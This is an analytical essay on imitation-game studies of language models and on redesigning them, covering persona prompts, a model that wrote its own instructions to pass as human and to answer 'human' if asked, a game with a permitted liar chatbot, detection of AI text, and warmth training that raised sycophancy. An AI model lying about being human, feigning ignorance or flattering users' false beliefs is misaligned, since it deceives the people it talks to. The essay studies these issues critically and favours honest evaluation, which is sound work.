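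Five minutes might be too short to catch a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study of 15-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they gave GPT-5 the same persona instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which was only marginally above chance after a statistical correction. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

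Even with the extra time, interrogators couldn't reliably identify the person, though it may have helped them a little. LLaMa's win rate among Prolific workers was nine points lower than in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's was about eleven points lower, but differences of that size could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but that is weak evidence about the effect of time because the model changed as well.

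### How the winning witnesses won

The evidence is strongest for the persona prompt, because the experiment compared the same model with and without it. The prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and added 18 points to LLaMa's. Jones and Bergen had chosen the prompt and models that did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. That was the only selection in the experiment, as nobody trained a model on the interrogators' verdicts.

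The best performer in a pilot usually looks better than it is, because some of its success was luck. Jones and Bergen avoided this by measuring the win rates again with new participants and preregistered hypotheses. They measured how well a model can pass for human when a carefully chosen prompt tells it to. They point out that a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt, in which case selection would act on the model itself.

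The persona gave the model a made-up life to describe in small talk. In 61% of games, interrogators made small talk, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details. A language model has no day or job, so it has to invent one, dodge the question or reveal that it is a machine. Inventing one seems to be easy, since questions about human experiences were among the least effective that interrogators asked. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training data contain so much writing about things like being in love.

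Interrogators cited style most often when explaining their verdicts, in 27% of cases, for example by saying that a witness had made a typo. Conversational flow came next, at 23%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. In UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would rather than by showing what they knew. The earlier single-witness study also found that style and social cues mattered more than traditional intelligence. But interrogators' explanations are weak evidence about causes, and nobody compared the same witness with and without typos.

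The models apparently didn't feign enough ignorance to match real people. When interrogators chose a witness as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge, they were right more often than when they gave most other reasons. One wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know." Further selection for a higher win rate would therefore favor models that hide more of what they know, as Turing expected machines to do with arithmetic.

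The experimenters hid one ability themselves. A language model can write a reply much faster than a person can type it, so the software delayed every message from a machine. On average, the delay in seconds was

$$d = 1 + 0.3\,n_{\text{reply}} + 0.03\,n_{\text{message}} + t,$$

where $n_{\text{reply}}$ is the number of characters in the machine's reply, $n_{\text{message}}$ is the number in the message it answers, and $t$ is a random thinking time. For a 40-character reply to a 50-character message, this gives 1 + 12 + 1.5 = 14.5 seconds before the thinking time. The second term corresponds to typing at about 40 words a minute. A reply of the full 300 characters would take more than 90 seconds, so a machine that wrote at length would use up much of a five-minute game.

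There is a good reason to include the delay, since without it an interrogator could probably have spotted the machine by its speed and learned nothing about its conversation. But the delay also contributes to the score, and because every machine in the study had it, we can't tell from the results how many wins depended on it.

ELIZA's 23% win rate shows that a machine can also win by behaving unlike the AI people expect. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it was sarcastic, and one didn't think an AI would be so rude. GPT-4o is far more capable, but it did no better without a persona to hide its usual manner. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than humans. It also means the winning behavior will change as people's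 ideas about AI change.

The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried standard tricks such as telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may just have been better interrogators. Knowing a lot about language models didn't reliably help, and neither did using chatbots often.

### What honest answers would cost

In 19% of games, interrogators asked directly whether a witness was human. A machine that answers "yes" says something false that helps it win. The evidence that this is deception is stronger than in most cases, because the prompt describes the game and tells the model to convince the interrogator that it is human. The model therefore had the information it needed to answer truthfully, although the prompt doesn't show what the model represents internally.

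Suppose the model played as before but told the truth when asked directly whether it was a machine. Assume that interrogators ask each witness at the average rate of 19%, that an honest answer always loses the game, and that the model would otherwise have won those games at its usual rate. GPT-4.5 with the persona would then win 0.81 × 73% = 59% of its games, and LLaMa about 46%. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.5 could admit to being a machine whenever asked and still beat the average human witness. Its win rate would fall below half only if more than about 31% of interrogators asked.

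This is very limited honesty, since the model would still be inventing a life for itself in the other games. If it also refused to invent personal details, and this lost it every game with small talk, it could win at most 0.39 × 73% = 28% of games. If none of the direct questions came up in the games with small talk, the figure would be 15%. ELIZA's score falls within this range.

These assumptions are probably too harsh, because a witness can sometimes avoid a personal question without losing. They are also too generous, because if interrogators learned that machines answered truthfully, all of them would ask, and an honest machine could win only when an interrogator refused to believe it. The best honest score is therefore close to zero.

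An uninstructed model is much closer to this honest player. Jones and Bergen say that a language model with no prompt would fail the test "for trivial reasons", such as admitting that it is an AI. This is a fair description of the game, but it also means that a model can fail the test for answering the central question correctly.

### A model that wrote its own instructions

Jones and Bergen's models needed people to tell them how to seem human. Bergen said the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. A more recent test suggests that this is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and let the model write the prompt. They described the experiment to it and asked for instructions that would make a language model respond credibly as the imitator.

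The model suggested playing a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35. It wrote that the aim was to seem credible as an ordinary person, not intelligent or helpful. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations, forgotten details and occasional evasive answers, and warned against lists and balanced arguments. It also recommended answering "human" if anyone asked. The researchers had said that the model would pretend to be a person, but they hadn't asked for any of these tactics. The approach, including the lie about being human, was much the same as the one designers of earlier chatbots had used.

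The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. Like the typing delay, it removed a clue that had little to do with conversation.

The 36 people who finished the experiment in May 2026 each acted as a judge and as a human witness. Judges sent each question to one person and to the model, and saw both answers together. They had no time limit and made a final choice after at least three questions. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, partly because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the formal written language.

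They conclude that the model passed. With so few games, this result is less certain than the San Diego results. Their measure is the share of right choices minus the share of wrong ones, which came to 0.03. The spread they report implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges' true accuracy could be as high as about two thirds. The study also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to show that its judges could identify one.

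The judges' reasons are more informative than the final score. After every question, judges made a provisional choice and explained it, which gave the researchers 178 verdicts to classify. Judges did worst when they relied on language. They mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 verdicts, always as a sign that the writer was human. Two of these verdicts were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

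One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what others think, in casual Finnish with a comma missing. The other recommended starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge decided that the first witness was the human because of its spelling and word forms, but it was the model. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, and better still when they used what they knew about the typical limits of language models, although the last result wasn't quite statistically significant.

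These comparisons depend on how the two researchers sorted the judges' reasons, and they at first disagreed on 39% of cases. The count for colloquial language is more reliable because the judges used the word themselves. In earlier imitation games between people from different social groups, language had been the best way to catch an impostor. It worked badly here because the machine had been prompted to write casual Finnish, which judges didn't expect from a machine.

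### Did Turing exclude tricks?

Gonçalves would say that contests like these have little to do with Turing's test. He blames Weizenbaum for turning a question about whether machines can learn into one about whether people can be fooled. He points out that ELIZA took only a few years to build, whereas Turing imagined a fifty-year project. His main evidence is a passage on learning machines in which Turing says human fallibility would arise naturally from learning, "without special 'coaching'". On this reading, the machine's mistakes should be a by-product of learning rather than a trick.

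The passage doesn't support quite so strong a claim. In the printed text, Turing says that fallibility is likely to be "omitted" in this natural way. Gonçalves takes this to mean omitted from the teaching, while Copeland thinks the word is a misprint. In the next sentence, which Gonçalves leaves out, Turing asks the reader to reconcile the point with an earlier part of the paper. His page numbers refer to a lost typescript, but Copeland estimates that the earlier part is near the discussion of deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, so Turing seems to have noticed the tension himself.

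Turing was also more open to tricks when he spoke on the radio. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* traces his last recorded statements on the subject to a 1952 BBC discussion. He said there that the machine has to "pretend to be a man", and that it would be allowed tricks such as waiting a little before answering or making spelling mistakes. Jones and Bergen's machines waited before answering because of the typing delay, and typos helped persuade some interrogators.

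Turing's statements are consistent if he objected to cheating in how a machine is educated but not to the machine misleading the interrogator during the game. In the 1951 lecture, he complained about an education that leaves the machine nothing to learn for itself. Gonçalves is therefore right that ELIZA isn't the kind of machine Turing had in mind, but Turing did not exclude a machine that learned to converse and then used tricks to win.

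Modern language models fall in between. They learned to write casually and make typos from human text, much as Gonçalves's reading requires, but the San Diego persona is a form of coaching. If coaching disqualifies a witness, only the results without the persona count, and in those both models lost clearly more often than they won. Even without the persona, the models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. The Finnish prompt is harder to classify because the model coached itself.

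### Can tricks beat a real person?

Jones and Bergen defend the result differently. They argue that slang and a few typos might make a machine plausible, but in a three-party game it has to seem more human than the real person more than half the time. A model can therefore fail for superficial reasons, but it "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone."

Their own data give this some support. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had almost the same win rate without the persona, but with it GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa 56%. Both had the same persona, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference. GPT-4.5 was apparently better at playing the character, which takes some skill with language and some grasp of what people expect. ELIZA had no such skill and won less than a quarter of the time.

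The argument is weaker as a general rule, because it assumes that beating a person requires something deeper than a trick. A model wins by fitting the interrogator's expectations better than the person does, and those expectations can be superficial or wrong. In the Finnish test, the judges who trusted colloquial language chose the model over a real person 15 times and the real person over the model twice. Each verdict was on a single answer, but for those judges style was enough to beat a human who had given a more specific and personal reply.

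The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage because nobody had coached them. Jones and Bergen say that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This would be useful to test. If coached people won back most of the lost rounds, then much of GPT-4.5's lead came from the character. If they didn't, the model would have to be better than people at judging what an interrogator wants to hear. Giving the same persona to a series of weaker models would also show how capable a model must be before the persona's tricks start to work.

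## Redesigning the imitation game

People run imitation games to learn whether a machine is intelligent, how well it could impersonate a person, or how good people are at spotting machines, but each game produces only a single win rate. When GPT-4.5 won most of its games at San Diego, the result reflected a combination of the model's ability, the persona prompt and the interrogators' mistakes. An evaluator interested in only one of the three questions can usually design a better test for it, and only a test of impersonation has to reward the machine for passing as human.

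### Testing intelligence without the pretense

The simplest change is to tell the judge which answers come from a machine and ask which answers are better. The machine then gains nothing by claiming to have had a childhood, and adding two numbers quickly and correctly counts in its favor.

Damassino's "Questioning Turing Test", which Pantsar describes, also scores something other than imitation. The machine conducts an inquiry, as a doctor or detective would, and the evaluator assesses whether it succeeds and how good its strategy is. A machine that reached the right diagnosis in six questions would presumably score higher than one that needed twenty.

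Pantsar proposes replacing the single interrogator with a community. An AI system joins an existing online group, such as mathematicians who exchange proofs, under a human-looking name and email address. Nobody tells the members that it is an AI. The system writes articles and discusses them, perhaps for a couple of years. The organizers then ask the members which newcomer was the machine, or ask them to rate the intelligence of everyone in the group. The system passes if the members can't pick it out, or if they rate it no lower than the others.

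Pantsar argues that this test isn't based on deception, because developers would train the system to do good mathematics, not to seem human. He accepts hiding a machine's identity but rejects designing its output to mislead. This distinction is reasonable, but Pantsar also expects the system to answer truthfully if a member asks whether it is a computer, and he counts that answer as failing the test. Selecting systems that pass would therefore favor those that lie when asked. Pantsar admits that developers could abuse the test in this way, and hopes that having to admit it in print would discourage them.

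The organizers would also be deceiving people who never agreed to take part. Pantsar acknowledges the ethical problem and says there are no plans to run the test. The test would still achieve much of what he wants if the organizers told the group that the newcomer was a machine. Members could still judge over two years whether its proofs were interesting and whether its comments helped, which would give them far more evidence than an interrogator gets in five minutes.

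### Measuring impersonation as a hazard

Someone estimating the risk of fraud should keep the standard game and look hard for a good persona prompt, as a fraudster would. A test without a persona prompt would have badly understated the danger from GPT-4.5.

Some frauds involve imitating a particular person to people who know them. *Who are you?* (2026) reports a small experiment that tested whether an AI could do this. In 7 of 10 games, judges found the AI more like its target than a human friend who was also imitating him. Against the target himself, the AI won 7 of 20 games. The samples are too small to establish that the AI imitates him better than a friend does, since the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 40% to 89%. But the experiment resembles this kind of fraud more closely than a test based on small talk with a stranger does.

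Evaluators should report the win rate from such a test with a model's other risk results, along with the prompt, the time limit and the kind of judge. They should keep it off leaderboards, where developers would compete to raise it, and nobody should train a model on the judges' verdicts.

### Scoring the judge

An evaluation meant to measure how well people detect machines should score the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) compared three kinds of judge on the same conversations. Undergraduates first played 616 games, each with a single witness, which was an AI in 395 of them. In a "displaced" test, 50 other people each read 50 of the transcripts and gave their own verdicts. In an "inverted" test, GPT-4o read the transcripts and gave its own verdicts.

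| Judge | Correct on human witnesses | Correct on AI witnesses | Correct overall | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | 71% | 60% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Person reading the transcript | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o reading the transcript | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58.5% |

The overall figures are hard to interpret because most witnesses were machines. A judge who always answered "AI" would also have been right 64% of the time. The last column, calculated from the others, weights both kinds of witness equally, so chance is 50%. By this measure, GPT-4o did better than its 49% suggests. Its main fault was calling 81% of witnesses human.

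Interrogators should have an advantage over readers. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, an interrogator can follow up a surprising answer and so has some control over the evidence. But the four-point difference between interrogators and readers wasn't statistically significant. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the interrogators may not have known which questions to ask. An earlier study found a 16-point gap, but its readers and interrogators came from different populations.

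Pantsar cites a tendency for interrogators to mistake people for machines more often than machines for people. Here they mistook 40% of the machines for people, but only 29% of the people for machines. Machines have probably improved faster than people have grown suspicious of them.

GPT-4o's performance is also out of date. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave newer models 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego experiment and asked which witness in each pair was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original interrogators in the same games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, reached 89%.

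The persona prompt fooled the language models too. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the witness had a persona, and GPT-5.5's fell from 93% to 58%. GPTZero's accuracy did not fall much, but it was only 59% against ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. They also warn that the newer models may have seen output from the older witnesses during training, which would make detection easier.

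A draw in the standard game can mean that the two texts don't differ or that the judges missed a difference, as Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers to short stories about irony, persuasion and misunderstanding, then trained a simple classifier on features such as length, typos and punctuation. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. People did better than chance with both models but found GPT-5 much harder to spot. Most of the information needed to identify GPT-5 was still in the text, so the judges were missing it. An organizer can check for this with little effort by running a classifier on the transcripts.

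### Finding the liar between two machines

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) removed the human witness from the game. At a science festival in Italy, visitors questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime, such as an offensive message sent from a hacked email account. Visitors knew that both were machines and that one had permission to lie. They could ask each up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off. The deceptive chatbot could also tell the truth when that was useful, so no single trick question would expose it.

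Players found the liar in 235 of 415 games, or 57%. Those who accused a chatbot outright were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't, possibly because an accusation let the liar deny it convincingly. The deceptive chatbot asked the player questions three times as often as the truthful one and used about twice as many hedging words. A statistical model using these habits, along with answer length and ellipses, identified the liar 76% of the time. Choosing the chatbot that wrote less would have worked 61% of the time.

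The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because the statistical model was trained on games in which the liar was already known. The habits may also be specific to GPT-4.1, which played both parts, or to its instructions, rather than signs of deception in general. Still, the useful clues were in how the chatbots talked, and the players mostly tested their claims instead.

An honest chatbot can do well in this game, since players spared the truthful one more than half the time. But the chatbot allowed to lie still survives only if the player reaches the wrong verdict. Organizers should therefore score only the player.

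A judge's score can also influence how models are trained. Hager and colleagues warn that someone could use their transcripts to train models that are harder to detect. *Dual Turing Test* (2025) instead proposes training that partly rewards models for being detectable.

### Changes that only make deceiving harder

Many proposed improvements to the imitation game still have the machine win by fooling the judge. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) combines several of them. In its simple test, a participant chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI, for a flat fee. In its enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side. The person's job was to help the judge, and both earned a bonus if the judge was right. Accuracy rose from 68% in the simple test to 93% in the enhanced test against a model with no persona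 prompt, and from 44% to 71% against the same model with one.

That is a large improvement, but each figure comes from only 29 to 41 people, and the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by the standards of the San Diego experiment. We also can't tell which change helped. Separate evidence on each is mixed:

- **Length.** Rahimov and colleagues cite a test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Yet GPT-5 won more than half of its 15-minute games at San Diego, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between a conversation's length and judges' accuracy.
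- **Expert judges.** In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. At San Diego, such knowledge didn't reliably help. Specific advice may work better. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), a hint raised judges' accuracy on simulated patients from 32% to 52%, with little change on human ones.
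- **Incentives.** A bonus gives judges a reason to try harder, but Rahimov and colleagues didn't test it separately from their other changes.
- **Shared background.** San Diego's students did slightly better than its online participants, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. In the Finnish test, a shared language and culture didn't get judges above chance.

None of these changes removes the reward for deceiving the judge. A machine that lies wins less often against a better judge, but an honest machine loses either way. If someone then selects the winners, the machines that got past a stricter judge will also tend to be more skillful liars.

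The human witness's instructions need more attention than they usually get. Hill, in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, asks whether the witness may lie, refuse a question or sulk, and whether they can win or lose. Experiments that answer these questions differently are different tests. Hill doubts that the truthful answers Turing recommended would help the interrogator much, and expects any objective to lead to maneuvering. The enhanced test has this problem because its bonus pays the witness for being believed, which could reward an invented story as well as a true one. Organizers can tell the witness to be truthful and volunteer helpful details, but this only gives the machine a stronger opponent.

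### A redesigned protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a machine answers customers' questions as well as a pharmacist does. The test could run as follows:

1. Pharmacists collect 200 real questions. A separate group writes a key for each, listing the facts a good answer must get right and the errors that would matter.
2. The machine and a pharmacist answer every question with the same reference books and these instructions: "Answer as well as you can. Say so when you don't know. Don't claim experience or qualifications you lack."
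3. An editor puts both answers into the same format without changing their content.
4. Another pharmacist, acting as judge, sees the two answers labeled "machine" and "pharmacist", and chooses the one a customer should receive.
5. A checker who doesn't know the verdict compares both answers with the key.
6. An answer earns one point if the judge chose it and the checker found no error that matters. Otherwise it earns nothing. The organizers report the machine's average and the pharmacist's average together.

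An honest machine could in principle score 100% in this version, but close to zero at best in the standard game. A particular machine's best score depends on how many of the questions it can answer correctly. In an invented example, a machine can answer 70% of the questions correctly. Judges choose its correct answers 60% of the time, its persuasive errors 50% and its "I don't know" 5%. The checker never rejects a correct answer.

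If the machine admits ignorance whenever it doesn't know, it scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 43.5%. If it bluffs instead, and the checker catches a share $c$ of its errors, it scores

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \times (1 - c).$$

With no checker, this is 57%, so bluffing does better than honesty. A checker who catches half of the errors lowers it to 49.5%, and one who catches 90% lowers it to 43.5%, the same as honesty. The labels remove the reward for posing as a person, but only very good checking removes the reward for bluffing. In the standard game, no amount of fact-checking could make honesty competitive.

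### Would judges be fair to a machine they know about?

The obvious objection is that the labels invite prejudice. Pantsar thinks hiding the players' identities was the brilliant part of Turing's proposal, because it guards against "meat chauvinism", the dogma that only biological systems can be intelligent. Turing noted a related problem in a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, writing that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training".

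One reply is that the pharmacist doesn't have to decide whether the machine is intelligent. Someone who is sure that machines can't think can still see that an answer gives the right dose. This reply is weaker when the two answers are about equally good, because prejudice could then determine which one the pharmacist prefers.

The organizers can also measure the prejudice by removing the labels for a random half of the judgments. If the machine scores ten points higher without them, the label lowers its score by roughly that much. With 100 judgments in each half, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so the comparison would need several hundred in each. Withholding the label doesn't require the machine to mislead anyone, but it brings back some reward for sounding human, because a prejudiced judge may try to guess which answer is the machine's. Developers should therefore use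 only the labeled half to choose between models. A prejudice against all machines would lower every model's score there, but it might not change their ranking much.

Hiding the machine's identity may also only postpone the prejudice. Pantsar notes that AI researchers were lukewarm about Eugene Goostman's success, and that no system has become generally accepted as intelligent by passing a Turing test. Gonçalves describes an "AI effect", in which people see a machine do a task and decide that the task never required intelligence. A judge who thinks this way can praise an anonymous answer, then withdraw the praise after learning that a machine wrote it.

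## Ratings of how human a system seems

Developers collect ratings of naturalness, warmth or humanness for synthetic voices, chatbots, game characters and simulated people. Unlike in an imitation game, the system has no opponent, and a judge who knows it is a machine can still rate it highly, so it can do well without deception. But a false claim about the machine's life or feelings may also raise the rating.

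### How people collect the ratings

In the usual listening test for synthetic speech, people hear short clips and rate the naturalness of each from 1 to 5. The average rating is called the mean opinion score. Listeners may give a 5 to a clear voice, a pleasant one, or one that could pass for a person on the phone, and the average doesn't distinguish between these. After meeting a character in a video game, players rate how believable or lifelike it was.

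In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to show human-like behavior either often or rarely. This behavior included claiming to be a person or to have a body or feelings, and building a relationship with the user. Each of 1,101 people chatted with one version for 10 to 20 minutes and then rated it on the Godspeed questionnaire, whose scales include fake to natural and machinelike to humanlike. The version with frequent human-like behavior averaged 4 out of 5, and the other averaged 3.25.

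These participants knew they were talking to an AI system, so the higher score didn't depend on hiding that. But the prompts changed many behaviors at once, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. If the restrained version made few false claims about itself, the best honest score in this experiment was probably between 3.25 and 4. False claims might then have added as much as 0.75 points, or nothing if friendliness accounted for the whole difference.

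In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in thousands of test conversations, and crowdworkers rated how human each side seemed in 290 of them. The simulated users averaged 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also one of the four chatbots, so much of the gap probably came from the role and its instructions. Real users weren't rated on the same scale, so it's hard to say how good 4.46 is. A simulated user can also seem entirely human and still ask questions that real users wouldn't.

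### Which cues make a system seem human

Raters are expensive, and Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, built a measure of human-like tone that doesn't need them. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}.$$

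On this measure, "Hello!" scores above zero and a piece of computer code below it. In chatbot answers, high scores were associated with pronouns, especially "I", and warm language, and low scores with long words, long sentences and an analytic style. The measure agreed reasonably well with the judgments of four students who knew the project. It uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so an opening pleasantry has a large effect on the score.

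There is less evidence on pauses. In *Who are you?*, where an AI imitated one of the researchers to his friends, the AI took about 25 seconds per turn, close to the human median of 26. Six of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI, and none of them mentioned its speed. A delay like this may prevent suspicion more than it makes a machine seem human.

Only some of the cues convey anything false to the rater. Cheng and colleagues collected or wrote the examples quoted in this table.

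| Kind of cue | Example | What a rater could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless style | "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions." | Nothing |
| Implied falsehood | "I can imagine how uplifting and comforting that feeling must be!" (about sun on the skin) | The system knows roughly how sunshine feels |
| Implied falsehood | A pause timed to look like typing | Somebody is typing |
| Explicit falsehood | "I am spending time with my 4 sisters" | The system has sisters |

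Some cues could go in more than one row. "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" is an honest answer about the capital of Malawi if the model is unsure, but a misleading one if somebody added the "maybe" to make it sound more like a person. Expressed feelings are even harder to classify. Cheng and colleagues regard warmth from a language model as insincere because the model has no emotions. Whether that is true of every model is disputed, but an evaluator can avoid the question by starting with claims about bodies, families and past events.

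Such claims can be easy to miss because they often come with good advice. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' sample conversations, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot sensibly recommends deep breaths and small goals, but adds that these have helped it too. That experience is made up, whether or not the claim also counts as deception.

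### Users don't always prefer the more human answer

Cheng and colleagues tested whether users prefer human-sounding systems, which would give developers a reason to raise humanness ratings. They used five collections of answers that people had compared, with hundreds of thousands of examples in total. In all five, the preferred answers were less human-like on average. The largest difference was about 4%, in PRISM, which contains many questions about values. Greetings were an exception, with the preferred ones about 3% more human-like, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

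These differences are small, and tone may not have caused them, because the two answers in a pair often came from different models. In one pair, GPT-4 explained how to animate part of a web page, while Falcon 40B, a weaker model, asked what the user meant. GPT-4's answer was less human-like, but it also answered the question, which is a better reason to prefer it. In another pair, the losing answer to "how old are you?" was "i am 30 years old", and the winner explained that it was an AI. The winner was both less human-like and more honest, so either could explain the preference.

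Cheng and colleagues' second experiment is a better test of tone. They took 500 pairs in which people had chosen the less human-like answer and trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to favor the chosen answers. Then they picked 500 new prompts on which the retrained model sounded clearly less human than the original, and had three raters compare the two models' answers to each one. The retrained model won 40% of these comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who liked the new answers called them less wordy. One disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things." Others liked the original because it was friendly and personable.

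This evidence suggests that a developer can make answers sound less human without losing many users' votes, though it doesn't establish that people dislike human-sounding answers. It all concerns general-purpose assistants, and Cheng and colleagues note that people seeking emotional support tend to want more empathy.

A benchmark can reward tone by accident as well. RewardBench tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. In one of its math sets, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a reward model could score well by penalizing that word. Its chat set has the opposite bias, and an answer that begins "Sure, I can help with that!" can beat one that gets straight to the point.

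### What warmth training does to accuracy

Warmth is a narrower quality than humanness, and training models for it can make them measurably less accurate and more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models seemed warmer.

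The researchers then asked the original and warm models factual questions from four tests. Warmth training raised the error rate on all of them:

| Test | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to about 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model responds that it is a sphere, while the warm model responds with sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

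Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so they don't seem to have simply lost what they knew.

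That last result doesn't settle whether the warm models knew the right answer and withheld it to be nice. A model can pick the right option on a multiple-choice test and still have no stable view when a sad user suggests something else. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark checks a model's beliefs separately, and that check would help to decide between the two explanations.

The models also learned from examples, not from raters' scores. The result shows what can happen when a model becomes warmer, whatever the method. A developer who compared the original and warm models only on a warmth scale would choose the warm ones and miss their extra errors. Prompting carries some of the same risk. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) prompted two of the original models to be warm. The effects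 were smaller and less consistent, but when users stated mistaken beliefs, errors rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

### Passing for a person and predicting one

Some simulations are meant to stand in for a particular person, for example to answer surveys or draft emails. A general humanness rating is of little use for these because the developer needs to know whether the simulation would do what the person would do. Testing whether friends mistake it for the person doesn't establish that either.

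*Who are you?* tests whether an imitator can pass as the interrogator's friend. The interrogator chats with both the friend and the imitator for up to ten minutes on a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When all the players were human, interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is close to guessing. The impersonators won the other 13, but those wins don't show that they could answer a survey as the friend would.

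The AI version imitated the paper's lead author. For each reply, Gemini 1.5 Pro received relevant excerpts from an archive of 434,085 messages, along with his personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Of the seven interrogators who chose the AI over the author, five said they relied on writing style. The others often noticed that the AI exaggerated his habits, using too many emojis and repeating "Yo bruh" three times.

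One participant called the AI incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't object, because the real man "would've pushed back." The AI had copied his writing style but failed to predict how he would react. The prompt's instruction to stay on topic may partly explain this failure. The prompt didn't mention an interrogator, a rival or any deception, and the experimenters had arranged the friends' false belief, so the transcripts are poor evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone.

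Predictive accuracy can be much worse than a convincing chat suggests. *Who are you?* cites 19 preregistered studies in which Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", models given more than 500 of a person's own survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real person's, a correlation that accounts for about 4% of the variation. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the person.

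A developer can measure how well a simulation matches a particular person by holding back some of the person's answers or decisions and testing whether the simulation predicts them. To interpret the result, the developer also needs to know how accurate it would be to guess the most common answer in the population, and how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. In an invented example, the simulation predicts 64% of the held-back answers, guessing gets 60%, and the person repeats 80% of their answers a month later. The simulation has then gained 4 of the 20 points available, though it might still fool all the person's friends.

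### Better scales

The simplest improvement is to ask about clarity, naturalness and humanness separately. A navigation voice has to be clear and easy to listen to, but it doesn't need to be mistaken for a person. The Godspeed questionnaire averages "natural" and "humanlike" together, so a developer who uses that score to choose a voice will select for humanness even if they only want naturalness. Separate questions may not be enough if raters who like a voice rate it higher on every question. Giving each question to different raters would reduce this problem, at some extra cost.

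Telling raters that the speaker is a machine is easy and removes the reward for hiding it. But the participants who gave the more human-like Gemini a 4 already knew it was a machine, and an invented childhood can make a chatbot more charming even to people who know what it is. Disclosure therefore needs to be paired with a penalty for false claims of experience.

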